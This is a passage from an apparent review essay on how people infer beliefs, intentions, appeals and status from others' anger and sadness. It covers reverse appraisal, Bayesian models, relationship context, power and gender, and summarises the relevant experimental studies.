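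Observers can also reason from an expression back to the person's beliefs and aims. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which participants read about a woman who put white powder in a colleague's coffee. The colleague then lived or died, and the woman showed a reaction such as surprise. Participants judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had wanted to harm the colleague. A Bayesian model closely matched their answers.

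With b for what the person believed and d for what the person desired, the general formula in the 2018 review is:

P(b,d|s,f) ∝ P(b,d) × Σ P(f|e) × P(e|b,d,s)

For each combination of belief and desire, the observer considers which emotions it would lead to after this outcome, and how likely each emotion is to produce this face. The observer then adds up the results for all the emotions (Σ). The prior P(b,d) is how plausible the combination was to begin with. The observer can therefore conclude that the woman expected her colleague to live, without having to choose one word for what she feels.

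This formula still assumes that a person's facial expression depends only on their emotion, but people can also fake expressions. For example, a poisoner who knows how an innocent person would react has a good reason to look surprised.

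## What an expression tells others beyond which emotion it is

People who describe a face in their own words often do more than name an emotion. Hess notes that they also guess what has happened (someone must have insulted him) and what is coming (she wants to hit somebody). Two employees can agree that their manager is angry but disagree about whom the manager blames and what the manager wants from them.

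### Reasoning back from the expression

Most people have a rough idea of which appraisals go with which emotions, so they can reason backwards from the emotion to the appraisal. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, call this *reverse appraisal*. In ordinary appraisal, an event and a person's state of mind together lead to an emotion. In reverse appraisal, the observer knows the event and the emotion and works out the state of mind:

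event + state of mind → emotion

event + emotion → state of mind

Suppose an employee sees the manager scowl on hearing that a client has received the wrong figures. From the appraisals that usually underlie anger, the employee can infer that the manager wanted the figures to be right, thinks somebody broke a rule and feels able to do something about it. The employee might then conclude that the manager has high standards and enforces them. If the manager had looked sad, the employee could still have inferred that the manager wanted the figures to be right, but would have had less reason to think that the manager blamed anyone.

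In 2010, Hareli and Hess tested how people infer character from emotional reactions. People judged a person who reacted to blame with anger to be more aggressive and self-confident than one who reacted with sadness. According to de Melo and colleagues, the appraisals that people attributed to the person statistically explained these judgments.

De Melo's team tested whether the same expression could lead to opposite conclusions. Forty people played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a computer character called Ethan, who always defected first and then copied the participant's previous choice. For some participants, Ethan smiled when both players had cooperated and looked regretful after exploiting the participant. For the others, Ethan smiled after exploiting them and looked regretful when both had cooperated. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds when Ethan's smiles followed mutual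 cooperation, but in only 24% when they followed exploitation. The sample was small, but the difference is hard to explain if a smile only puts people in a better mood.

In the next experiment, the team replaced some of the faces with sentences. Instead of smiling, Ethan told participants that he liked the outcome, and instead of looking regretful, he said that he disliked it and blamed himself. The sentences had the same effect as the faces on how much cooperation people expected from him. This fits the idea that people had mainly used the face to infer how Ethan appraised the outcome, and three further experiments supported the same sequence of steps.

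A partner's expressions may affect people's choices less when people can also consider what the partner has done. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* used similar patterns of expression in the same game. The partner's expressions strongly affected how players felt, while the partner's earlier decisions strongly affected what they chose.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, turned reverse appraisal into a formula. The observer tries to estimate v, the weight that a partner gives to other people's gains compared with his or her own. With c for the partner's choice, f for the expression and o for the outcome of the round, the formula is:

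P(v|c,f,o) ∝ P(c|v) × P(f|v,o) × P(v)

The observer starts with the partner's reputation, P(v), and after each round estimates how likely a person with values v would be to make this choice and then show this expression. The formula has no separate term for an emotion label. In the model, selfish and fair-minded partners both get angry when somebody exploits them, so that anger does little to distinguish them. Joy after exploiting somebody is much better evidence of selfishness.

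The team applied the model to an earlier experiment with 711 players. Its estimates correlated at 0.36 with the players' final ratings of their partner's reputation. The model therefore captures part of how people judge a partner, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

### Working out what happened and who caused it

An observer who knows what a person wants can use that person's expression to work out what happened. In *Drawing Inferences From Emotion Expressions* (2018), Hareli, Elkabetz and Hess showed 416 people photographs of an invented ball game that resembled boules. After the last throw, participants saw a close-up of one spectator who looked happy, awed or neutral. The colour of the spectator's shirt showed support for the player's team, the opposing team or neither. Hess's review describes participants as deducing the rules of the game, but they rated how well the player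 had thrown.

Participants thought the throw was good when a supporter looked happy and poor when an opponent looked happy. A neutral face had the reverse effect. An opponent who didn't smile suggested a good throw, because a poor one would have pleased them. Awe suggested an excellent throw whichever side the spectator was on. Participants recognised the expressions as the researchers intended, so the opposite conclusions they drew from happiness are a simple case of the middle claim.

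Hareli and colleagues attribute the difference between awe and happiness to how specific the appraisals behind them are. Happiness goes with almost any welcome event, while awe in a game implies that someone did something extraordinary. By the same reasoning, observers should depend less on context when they interpret an event from anger than from sadness, because only anger implies a broken norm. The ball game study did not test this, but in earlier studies people inferred a norm more easily from bystanders' anger than from their sadness.

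Expressing anger also affects whom others hold responsible. *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* (van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt, 2015) compared anger with regret and, in its last study, with disappointment, but did not test sadness. In one study, 179 people imagined a friend telling them about a car accident. The friend was angry or regretful, or the story did not mention an emotion. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the friend or another person had caused the friend's emotion.

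| Friend's emotion | Caused by the friend | Caused by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.90 | 5.27 |
| None mentioned | 4.66 | 4.13 |
| Regret | 5.56 | 3.36 |

Participants also held the other person more responsible for the accident itself when the friend was angry (4.65) than when the story mentioned no emotion (3.90). If this carries over to real conversations, a driver who caused a crash might shift some of the blame by telling the story angrily. But participants only read the words "angry" and "regretful" and never saw or heard the friend, so the study shows what people conclude when they don't have to recognise the emotion themselves. In another study, about a job interview, participants took anger as a sign of injustice, while disappointment made them more willing to help.

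People often draw the wrong conclusion from an expression. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) showed 93 people silent five-second clips of contestants learning the result of the television game show from Houlihan's thesis. Observers picked the right one of four outcomes 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When both contestants had tried to take the whole jackpot and so won nothing, observers were right only 15.9% of the time. They usually thought that these contestants had agreed to share, and the more confident they were, the more often they were wrong. Observers could not make this kind of mistake in the ball game, because the throw was always the same and the spectators were posing.

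Observers also use expressions to predict what a person will do. The Jewish Press describes a study in which 213 people judged two-second clips of baseball pitchers, each ending as the ball left the pitcher's hand. Cheshin, one of the researchers, said the pitcher's expression gave a clue to the throw.

### What the expresser wants people to do

An angry person may want an apology, or help, or only to be left alone. Scarantino, Hareli and Hess (2021), in *Emotional Expressions as Appeals to Recipients*, studied which appeals people see in a face. They showed each of 753 participants one posed photograph of anger, fear, happiness, sadness or disgust. Half the participants imagined that they had caused the emotion themselves, and half that they were watching a reaction to somebody else. After writing down the event they had imagined, participants rated how much the person in the photograph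 wanted them to do each of seven things:

- help or take the person's side
- repair the relationship
- celebrate
- stop what they were doing
- comply with the person's demands
- empathise
- take warning about the situation

The researchers called an appeal a *core appeal* if participants rated it above all the others. The table lists the core appeals for anger and sadness and the other appeals that participants rated clearly above the rest.

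| Expression | Who caused it | Core appeal | Other strong appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | The observer | None | Stop, take warning, comply, empathise |
| Anger | Somebody else | Empathise | Help or take sides, stop, take warning, comply |
| Sadness | The observer | Empathise | Stop |
| Sadness | Somebody else | Empathise | Help or take sides |

Participants recognised the emotions equally well regardless of who had caused them, but the appeals they saw in the expressions depended on the cause. This is the kind of result needed to support the middle claim. However, each participant imagined a different event, and those who imagined insulting somebody may have had a more serious situation in mind than those who imagined being a bystander.

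The ratings partly support Hess's point that anger is a warning to an offender but a call for a witness to join in. Witnesses, unlike offenders, saw a strong appeal to help or take sides. But witnesses also saw a warning in the anger, and they thought the angry person wanted empathy most of all. The colleague at the next desk may therefore keep out of the way instead of taking the manager's side.

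Anger implies more than sadness does about what went wrong, yet it had no core appeal for the people who had caused it. A person can know exactly which rule he broke and still not know whether to apologise, undo the damage or leave the room. Scarantino and colleagues suggest that observers need more context to narrow the appeals down. For example, the warning should matter less to observers who have reason to believe that the angry person will not attack. A wife who has seen her husband lose his temper many times has this kind of knowledge about him, which a stranger in a car park lacks.

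In a second study, 618 people rated the appeals and what they felt inclined to do in response. The pattern of appeals was almost the same as in the first. People were generally willing to do what they thought the person wanted, and only 6 of 70 comparisons showed clear reluctance. They were less inclined to do nothing when they had caused the emotion than when they had only witnessed it. Participants were responding to a photograph of a stranger, and the researchers wonder whether people would be so obliging in real life.

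### Three accounts of how expressions influence people

Van Kleef's theory of *emotions as social information*, as van Doorn and colleagues describe it, holds that an expression can influence an observer through inferences, the observer's own emotional reactions, or both. In *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making*, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2010) ask how people would treat a friend who arrives late looking guilty. An observer might infer that the friend knows he is at fault, and the observer's irritation might also fade. Van Kleef and colleagues had earlier found that people concede to angry negotiators because they infer that their opponents have ambitious goals.

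Scarantino's *theory of affective pragmatics* compares expressions with speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising or ordering. It holds that a person who expresses an emotion does four things at once. The manager who scowls expresses anger, presents the wrong figures as a serious lapse, commits to doing something about it and tries to get the employee to act. Expressions are less precise than language, because a speaker can use a sentence to do just one of these things. The manager need not intend any of the four. Scarantino and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to hide fear but lets some of it show, and so still appeals for help.

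Fridlund's *behavioural ecology view*, which he later developed with Crivelli, treats facial displays as tools for dealing with other people. A display indicates what a person is about to do or wants somebody else to do, and need not express a feeling. Tears may be a request for comfort, and a scowl may be a threat to attack unless the other person backs off. Scarantino and colleagues object that such a threat combines an intention with a request, which researchers should study separately. Fridlund's case rests partly on evolution. Russell (2015) explains in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* that an animal would be at a serious disadvantage if it automatically showed its true emotions to its enemies.

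The accounts differ in how they treat a wife who scowls during an argument without feeling angry. Fridlund can explain the scowl without mentioning anger, as an attempt to make her husband back down. Scarantino would say she expresses anger without feeling it. Van Kleef's theory predicts her husband's response from what he infers and how he feels, not from her feelings. All three accounts fit the middle claim, because the same scowl can serve a different purpose or support a different inference in another argument.

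### Whether people express more when others are watching

If expressions are mainly for other people, they should change when nobody is there to see them. The best-known test is Kraut and Johnston's 1979 study of bowlers, which separated being happy from interacting with other people. According to Russell, the bowlers rarely smiled when they were happy but not interacting with anyone.

People sometimes smile when they are alone. Fridlund responds that they may still have an audience in mind. This is plausible for a man who remembers a friend's joke, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Fridlund can explain away a solitary smile by assuming the person imagined an audience. Russell makes a similar complaint about basic emotion theorists, who can explain away almost any missing smile with a display rule unless they specify the rules beforehand.

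For *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* (2024), Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues filmed 80 people in the UK through their webcams as they watched amusing, frightening and neutral film scenes, either alone or with someone they knew. Software measured 18 facial movements. The researchers reasoned that movements that evolved for communication should increase in company, while accidental signs of an inner state should not.

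Heesen and colleagues found no reliable increase in overall facial movement when participants had company. Movements of the mouth, cheeks and jaw increased, while most movements of the brows and eyes changed little. The researchers had expected a difference between the upper and lower face because people seem to have more voluntary control over the lower part. Participants also gestured more in company. During the frightening scenes, for example, they gestured in 35% of cases with company and 19% alone, although the overall estimate for gestures was only just distinguishable from no effect.

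This partly supports Fridlund, since company affected some movements and not others. But none of the film scenes was chosen to make people angry or sad, so the results can't establish that lowered brows are an involuntary sign of anger or that a downturned mouth is meant for others. Company can also suppress an expression. Heesen and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Wagner in which people talking about bad experiences showed less negative emotion with somebody than alone.

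Neuroscience also gives some support to Fridlund's view that a display need not reflect a feeling. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 49 articles which concluded that feeling an emotion and expressing it are at least partly separate, because people regulate what they show. However, an expression that people regulate can still have begun with a feeling.

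### Are these only consequences of the expression?

A critic could accept these findings and still object that blame, warnings and requests are effects of an angry expression rather than part of its meaning, just as slamming a door may wake a baby without waking the baby being part of what the slam means.

Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, distinguish effects of expressions that depend on what a person infers from those that work through conscious feelings or unconscious reactions. A dinner host's disgusted face may spoil a guest's mood without the guest inferring anything from it. If the host smiles and the guest takes this as permission to try an unfamiliar drink, the guest has understood something that a nod could also have conveyed.

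An experiment by Hofree and colleagues, which Zhang and Winkielman describe, separates understanding a smile from catching the smiler's mood. Participants played dice with a humanlike robot that was either their teammate or their opponent, and they learned the result from the robot's expression. They smiled more when they had won, whether they learned it from a teammate's smile or an opponent's frown. When an opponent's smile meant they had lost, they frowned. Text messages with the same news had similar though weaker effects.

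Another problem with the objection is that understanding a request differs from granting it. In the second study by Scarantino and colleagues, participants thought an angry person wanted them to comply with his or her demands more than they felt inclined to do so. Their reluctance was a consequence of the expression, but they must have recognized the demand in the expression to be able to resist it.

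The emotion label alone cannot tell observers what an angry person wants, because people who recognised the same anger saw different appeals in it depending on who had caused it. This holds even if, as a critic might argue, observers recognise only anger in the face and deduce the rest from what they know about angry people. Scarantino and colleagues leave open whether observers start from the label or from the appraisals. In conversation, a guest who remarks that the room is cold is literally describing the temperature, but most hosts understand that the guest would like them to close the window. A basic emotion theorist could likewise treat anger as the literal meaning of a scowl and the appeal as something observers work out from the situation.

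## How a relationship and its history change the meaning

In the experiments on appeals, participants looked at a photograph of a stranger. In *Understanding and accounting for relational context is critical for social neuroscience*, Clark-Polner and Clark (2014) find the same limitation in most brain research on how people perceive emotion. Yet much of the anger and sadness people face comes from relatives, friends and colleagues. A husband who hears his wife say "I can't believe you did that" knows how she usually talks to him, how their last quarrel ended and whether she tends to forgive him.

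### Emotions that arise between people

In Mesquita and Boiger's *sociodynamic model* (*Emotions in Context*, 2014), a wife's anger at her husband arises within their interaction and changes it in turn. Suppose she raises her voice, he goes quiet, and his silence makes her angrier. A list of what each of them felt would leave out this loop. Mesquita and Boiger argue that nobody could properly describe a couple's emotions during a dispute without describing the dispute. The description would also need the couple's history, which does more than help the husband interpret his wife's anger, because a relationship makes some exchanges easier and others harder.

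The model has much in common with Barrett's theory, but in this model less of an emotion's construction happens inside the head. Other people can encourage or block an emotion while it is still developing. Children's aggression, for example, is more likely when family members withdraw or reduce their demands. Mesquita and Boiger take no position on what an emotion consists of inside a person, so an appraisal theorist could accept the model too.

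Mesquita and Boiger suggest that anger at a boss may be a different emotion from anger at a child, and that anger in a soured relationship may differ from anger in a flourishing one. They offer no study that compares these cases directly. An employee angry with a boss might keep a straight face and complain to a colleague later, while a parent angry with a child can send the child upstairs. An angry wife in a good marriage may want her husband to change something and expect that he will, but if the marriage has gone sour, she may only want to hurt him.

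The Turkish word *kızgınlık* refers to anger in intimate relationships and connotes sadness or disappointment. According to Mesquita and Boiger, no English word covers the same range of feelings. English-speaking spouses can be angry and disappointed at once, but they need more than one word to say so. Mesquita and Boiger suggest that having the concept may itself affect the emotion, because people have more opportunity to apply it. They also advise specifying how *kızgınlık* and "anger" are alike before comparing them. The word is much better evidence of how Turkish speakers categorize episodes of anger than of how Turkish spouses look or sound when they are angry.

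Mesquita and Boiger derive three predictions from the model and state what would falsify each.

| Prediction | What would falsify it | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions change along with the social situation | The type of emotion alone determines its course, or people's emotions neither depend on nor affect those of people close to them | The duration of an emotion follows the course of the event; partners influence each other's emotions in ways that depend on their history |
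| Emotions that bring social rewards occur more | Rewards do not predict how frequent or intense an emotion is | Emotions that a culture values tend to be more common and intense there; they consider the question open for interactions and relationships |
| The appraisals, bodily changes, expressions and behaviour in an emotion vary between contexts | Every instance of an emotion has the same pattern | No single appraisal seems necessary or sufficient for anger; friends' expressions and appraisals of amusement are more alike than strangers' |

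The model could pass some of these tests too easily. Hardly anyone believes that spouses have no effect on each other's emotions, and basic emotion theorists also expect anger to vary from one episode to the next. A harder test would be whether the relationship predicts the pattern better than the emotion does. For example, anger at a boss might resemble fear of a boss more than it resembles anger at a child. Mesquita and Boiger reply that falsifiability is only one way to judge a theory, and they value theirs more for the questions it raises and the findings it connects.

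The closest evidence Mesquita and Boiger offer on how people show anger to a boss is a study by Van Coillie, Van Mechelen and Ceulemans (2006), *Multidimensional individual differences in anger-related behaviors*. They report that particular combinations of angry responses went with particular types of situation, such as whether the target had higher or lower status than the angry person. The study concerns how angry people behave, and observers may or may not take that into account. A colleague who knows that people hold back in front of a boss should not assume a slight frown there means slight anger.

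In *Balancing emotions between constraints and construction*, Semin (2012) accepts that people construct emotions in their relationships but objects that important limits on how humans function constrain this process. Mesquita and Boiger agree that biology constrains emotions. They add that people everywhere have only a few ways of dealing with one another: dominating or submitting, approaching or keeping their distance, and opposing or giving way. Anger could therefore be similar across cultures partly because relationships are similar across cultures.

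In *Faces, Words, and Emotions*, Parkinson applies a similar idea to the face. He treats facial movements and words as part of an emotion between people, while the familiar view treats them as results of an emotion inside one person. For him, the wife's scowl is part of the anger between her and her husband. The middle claim doesn't depend on Parkinson's view, since a boss and a child could take the same anger differently either way.

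### Expectations of care

Clark and her colleagues distinguish *communal* relationships, in which people look after each other's welfare without expecting repayment, from *exchange* relationships, in which they give benefits and expect something in return. Most people have a communal relationship with a close friend and an exchange relationship with a plumber. The name of a relationship is only a rough guide to its type, because partners in some intimate relationships also keep track of what each gives and receives, as *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* notes. Communal relationships also vary in strength, which researchers can measure by how much one person would give up for the other, including time and effort.

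Clark-Polner and Clark use this distinction to reinterpret an experiment in which 24 people looked at strangers' faces. Participants judged anger to be more intense when the stranger looked straight at them rather than away. This makes sense for strangers, since one who glares at you is more likely to be a threat than one who glares at something else. But if a wife scowls at a letter from the bank, her husband may take the scowl as a call for help. If she scowls at him, he may want to defend himself and also feel some responsibility for her. Clark-Polner and Clark think results for partners would almost certainly differ from those for strangers, but the experiment did not include partners.

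In three studies, Chughtai, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Relationship Functions Predict Emotion Expression Appropriateness and Perception Frequency*, found that emotional expression was more appropriate and more frequent in kinds of relationship that people expect to provide care, and less so in those they expect to serve transactions. A review chapter, *How Communal Relational Contexts Shape (and Are Shaped by) Emotional Lives* (2026), similarly links communal relationships with greater expression of emotions that signal a person's own needs, and links negative emotion with a failure to respond to such needs. For example, a husband who keeps reading while his wife cries has let her down, but a plumber who keeps working while she cries is probably being tactful.

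People seem to treat a romantic partner's distress as a reason to help. PsyPost's *Expressing negativity improves support from romantic partners, new research finds* describes three studies. In the first two, participants gave more caring and helpful responses when a message asking for support contained more distress, whether the problem was serious or minor. In the third, couples discussed real problems, and more negative emotion again went with better support. The studies covered negative emotion in general, so they don't show that sadness works better than anger. They also don't show that partners respond more than strangers would, since everyone giving support was a romantic partner.

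Cause and effect are harder to tell apart in the real conversations. Ruan, Reis and colleagues report in *Can I Tell You How I Feel?* that people express more emotion when they see their partner as responsive. A woman may cry in front of her husband because he has comforted her before. Her tears would then coincide with good support even if they did not improve it.

### What they think the other person is up to

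Past quarrels also affect what people think an angry partner intends and what they expect to happen next. Fehr, Baldwin and colleagues found in *Anger in Close Relationships* that angry people's reactions depended on how they expected their partner to respond. If past quarrels have led a wife to expect her husband to walk out, she may say nothing, and he may conclude that she isn't angry.

Such expectations can produce the behaviour that people fear. *Links between Couples' Cynical Hostility and Mental Health* describes a "vicious cycle" in which people who expect hostility act on that expectation, and others respond with hostility. For example, a husband who is convinced that his wife wants to humiliate him may take a complaint about the washing-up as an insult and insult her in return, after which her next complaint may well be an insult.

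Murphy, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *A dyadic daily diary investigation of partner-schema structures on relational well-being*, measured how closely connected each person's beliefs about their partner were, then followed the 260 couples for 14 days. How these beliefs fitted together was related to how much people brooded about the relationship, including how much more they brooded on days with a conflict. This fits the idea that people's existing beliefs about a partner partly shape how they react to a quarrel. But the diaries did not record what anyone took a particular scowl to mean, and quarrels could also have shaped the beliefs.

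### When an expression is out of character

Clark-Polner and Clark give the example of a woman whose husband has sent her flowers every week for thirty years. She may feel nothing when she accepts the next bouquet. Similarly, a raised voice can have less effect when the speaker is always loud.

Ong's formula for combining cues can represent this if the observer knows how often a particular person makes an expression when they feel the emotion and when they don't. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the person is angry, then hears a raised voice.

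| Speaker | Raises voice when angry | Raises voice when not angry | Chance of anger after a raised voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, judged by people in general | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Husband who is often loud | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| Father who hardly ever raises his voice | 20% | 0.5% | 91% |

When angry, the father raises his voice less often than the stranger does, but he almost never raises it otherwise, so his raised voice is the best evidence of anger. A visitor who doesn't know the family might worry about the husband and not realize that the father is probably angry.

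The calculation also shows how familiarity can mislead. The family of a woman who has always cried easily may be slow to notice when something is badly wrong, because they correctly treat her tears as weak evidence of serious trouble. The experiments that tested Ong's formula on faces mostly used strangers or invented characters, so they don't show how well families keep track of such differences.

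### Anger, contempt and hatred

An expression can also suggest whether the relationship has a future. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of a best friend who criticises you in public. You might walk away, scream or try to talk about it, and researchers have looked for links between these responses and anger, contempt and disgust.

Fischer and Roseman (2007), in *Beat Them or Ban Them*, found that angry people tended to attack in the short term but reconcile later, while contempt went with rejecting the other person in both the short and long term. Contempt often grew out of earlier anger. It was more likely when people were not close and felt they had little control over what the other person did. Anger may therefore imply that the angry person still thinks the other can change. If a wife stops shouting at her husband and begins to roll her eyes, he has some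 reason to think that things have got worse, even though she is quieter.

Research on newlyweds suggests that open criticism can help when a couple has serious problems. Live Science's *Tough Love* describes work by the psychologist McNulty with 72 couples who reported on their marriages over five years and 135 newlyweds who did so over one year. Couples with severe problems did better when they blamed each other or demanded change. PsyPost's *Forgiveness in marriage can have unintended negative effects* (2012) reports that an angry but honest conversation can be uncomfortable at first but benefit the relationship later. McNulty did not assign couples to criticise each other, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how much hope they still had for the marriage.

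Hatred between groups may change the effects of anger in a similar way. In *Anger, Hatred, and the Quest for Peace* (2011), Halperin and colleagues made Israelis angry with Palestinians in the weeks before a peace summit. The anger increased support for compromise among people with little hatred and reduced it among those with a lot. Because the experimenters created the anger, this is better evidence of cause than the marriage studies, but they did not create the hatred. They also studied how anger affected the people who felt it and did not test how Palestinians would have read it.

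### Experiments that change the relationship

Researchers can't assign people to long relationships, so they compare existing ones, which differ in many ways at once, or create brief ones in the laboratory.

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional Evaluations from Partners and Opponents Differentially Influence the Perception of Ambiguous Faces*, asked 35 students to imagine they were in a debating competition. The students read what a teammate, an opponent or a stranger in the audience thought of them, then saw a surprised face presented as that person's and rated how pleasant or unpleasant it was. A surprised face suits this test because people can take it either way.

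After a negative remark, students rated the face as more unpleasant when it belonged to a teammate. The relationship made no reliable difference after praise or a neutral remark. The table gives the average ratings for negative remarks, where a lower number means more unpleasant. Twenty other people had rated the remarks beforehand, without the faces.

| Source of the negative remark | Remark alone (1 to 7) | Surprised face (six-point scale) |
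|---|---|---|
| Teammate | 1.87 | 2.05 |
| Stranger | 2.12 | 2.25 |
| Opponent | 2.61 | 2.34 |

The two columns have the same order, which makes the result hard to interpret. The students may have rated the teammate's face lower only because they had just read a more unpleasant remark. But praise from a teammate was also more pleasant than praise from anyone else, and this had no reliable effect on how they rated the faces. Ratings depended far more on what the person had said than on who had said it, averaging 4.58 after praise and 2.21 after criticism. The teammate was also imaginary, and so a poor substitute for a friend.

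Clark-Polner and Clark describe an experiment that gave participants a short but real history with another person, who treated them fairly or unfairly in an economic game. The participants then watched that person in pain. When a fair player suffered, brain areas that respond to pain were active in both men and women. When an unfair player suffered, men showed less of this activity and more in areas related to reward, and the men with more reward activity expressed a stronger desire for revenge. The women's response to pain did not drop significantly. Because the experimenters decided who met a fair player, the treatment probably caused the difference in response. The experiment concerns pain rather than sadness, but a man might well feel similar satisfaction at the tears of someone who had cheated him.

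Comparisons of existing relationships leave more explanations open. In one brain study that Clark-Polner and Clark discuss, adults responded more strongly in several areas to their own infant's distress than to an unknown infant's. This might be because they cared more about their own child, or because they had seen that child's face thousands of times. The history of the relationship also seemed to matter. Participants who had a harder time after the birth showed a weaker response in the amygdala, an area involved in emotion, to their own infant's happy face relative to an unknown infant's. We can't tell from these differences in brain activity what the participants thought either infant wanted.

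Relationships also affect whether people copy an expression. Hess reports that people usually mimic someone less when they have a negative attitude toward that person, and are more likely to interpret the person's expressions as hostile. Likowski and colleagues found the effect on mimicry even when participants had formed their attitude only by reading a story about the person, which makes it easier to separate the effect of attitude from that of long acquaintance.

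People also mimic members of their own group more than outsiders, and they mimic an expression less, or not at all, if they consider it inappropriate. According to Hess, mimicry can create warmth between people, and its absence can create coolness. If a man looks sad while telling a story and his friend's face doesn't change, he may wonder what he has done wrong. The friend may still have recognised the sadness, since there is little evidence that people need to copy an expression to recognise it.

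### Does knowing someone make people more accurate?

People often misread strangers' spontaneous expressions. In a study by Hess and colleagues that used still pictures, participants identified sadness correctly 32% of the time, anger 48% and happiness 73%. When the researchers tested people again more than two years later, those who had done badly tended to do badly again. Even so, people are generally confident that they can read emotions.

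Hess argues that this confidence may be less misplaced than it appears from the figures. People can only match the face in a stranger's photograph to a typical pattern, but with somebody they know, they can also take that person's perspective and work out what he or she probably feels. This is plausible, but it would make people more accurate only when what they know is relevant and up to date. A husband who assumes every evening that his wife is annoyed about the dishes may often be right without looking at her, but he may be just as confident on an evening when she is worried about her mother instead.

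Hess notes that people overestimate how clear and intense their expressions are. This can make the misunderstanding worse, because the wife may think her worry is obvious and take his remark about the dishes as indifference.

People can misread each other's emotions even in close relationships. *Love Lost in Translation* reports that people with an avoidant attachment style, who tend to be uncomfortable with intimacy, misperceived their partners' positive emotions when couples talked about love. The researchers couldn't analyze negative emotions in the same way because between 70% and 85% of participants gave their partner's negative emotions the lowest possible rating.

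To separate accuracy from confidence, researchers could film people reacting to events, ask them what they felt, and show the films, with the events cut out, to their friends and to strangers. The viewers would say what they thought the person felt and how sure they were. Some reactions would have to be out of character, since friends could guess the usual ones from knowing the person's habits. If friends were more accurate than strangers only about the usual reactions but more confident about all of them, familiarity would give them unwarranted confidence about the unusual ones.

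Even an accurate reading may not help the person who is upset. A husband can know exactly why his wife is close to tears and still ignore her. Psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that understanding a partner's distress did not make people respond helpfully unless they also cared about it, according to *Responsive Partners Show Two Kinds of Empathy*, a report by the Association for Psychological Science.

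## How role, status and gender change the meaning of anger and tears

A husband can use years of marriage to interpret his wife's anger. A new employee has no such history with an angry manager, but knows that managers can fire people. Strangers who see someone angry or in tears usually know, or think they know, something about that person's job, age, gender and race. Some of the conclusions they draw from this are sound, and others are prejudiced.

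### Power and the right to be angry

The psychologist James Averill called power an "entrance requirement" for anger. As Hess explains it, anger is less effective and seems less legitimate when the person has no power to back up the threat. The five-year-old with the toppled tower is clearly angry but can do little about it, so the adults smile.

Power here can mean being able to act on anger or being seen as entitled to it, and people may have only one of these. An armed robber can act on his anger, but nobody thinks he has a right to it. A pensioner whose builder has disappeared with the deposit has a right to be angry but may have no way to get the money back. Managers usually have both kinds of power, because they can discipline people and others see correcting mistakes as part of their job.

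A person's capacity to do harm seems to affect how angry they look. According to *If looks could kill*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, people look angrier to observers when holding everyday objects that could serve as weapons. The entry lists a 2025 replication as mixed, although this basic result held up.

Rank can affect whether people think someone is entitled to be angry. Hess, Adams and Kleck, in *When Two Do the Same, It Might Not Mean the Same*, describe a study by Maybury in which people judged anger from high-status characters to be more appropriate than anger from lower-status characters, and more a response to the situation. This second judgment affects what people treat as the problem. Colleagues who think a manager is angry because some figures are wrong will look at the figures, but if they put a trainee's anger about the same figures down to temper, they will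 focus on the trainee's behaviour instead.

People should also respond differently to capacity than to entitlement. Tiedens (2001), in *Anger and Advancement Versus Sadness and Subjugation*, points out that people willingly follow someone whose authority they accept, but obey someone who merely intimidates them only while that person can watch and punish them. An employee who only fears the manager may check the figures carefully only when the manager is in.

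In Tiedens, Ellsworth and Mesquita's *Sentimental Stereotypes*, participants believed that high-status people feel more angry than sad or guilty when things go wrong. Participants also inferred status from emotion. After reading about an angry character and a sad, guilty one, they thought the angry character had higher status.

This belief is partly right about who shows anger but may be wrong about who feels it. *Anger at work* (Porat and Levy Paluck, 2024) cites Sloan's analysis of 320 incidents of workplace anger from a 1996 US survey. High-status workers reported less anger than low-status workers but were three times as likely to report showing it.

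A trainee's calm face is therefore weaker evidence of calm than a manager's. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being angry, and neither shows anger without feeling it. When angry, the manager shows it 60% of the time and the trainee 20%. If both look calm, the chance of anger falls to 9% for the manager but only to 17% for the trainee.

### Does anger raise a person's status?

Tiedens tested whether people think an angry person deserves more status. In three experiments, participants saw a man express either anger or sadness.

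| Who expressed the emotion | Participants | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Clinton, testifying about the Lewinsky scandal | 54 students | Support for his staying in power: 73.3 | 58.3 |
| An actor playing a politician | 76 students | Likelihood of voting for him (1 to 11): 5.0 | 3.7 |
| A job applicant | 91 business students | Suggested salary: $53,700 | $41,330 |

The Clinton result is hard to interpret because in the angry clip he criticised Paula Jones's lawyers, while in the sad one he admitted that his relationship with Monica Lewinsky was wrong. The students said afterwards that sadness would have served him better.

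The other two experiments avoided this problem. The actor gave the same speech about terrorism in both versions. The applicant told the same story about losing a client after he and a co-worker lost each other in traffic, except for one sentence, in which he said he had felt either angry or "sad and guilty". Participants thought the angry politician and the angry applicant were more competent but less likeable, and the competence ratings statistically explained the difference in status. Tiedens also asked 125 other people about a similar story, and they held the angry character less responsible for losing the client (2.95 out of 7) than the sad one (3.56). Anger may therefore make people look competent partly by shifting blame away from them.

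However, only 19% of participants would have hired the angry applicant, compared with 38% for the sad one. Tiedens suggests that anger may help only those who already belong to a group. In a fourth study, at a software company, workers whose colleagues rated them as often angry had more promotions and higher pay. But only 24 of the department's 50 people fully participated, and promotion may have made people freer to show anger.

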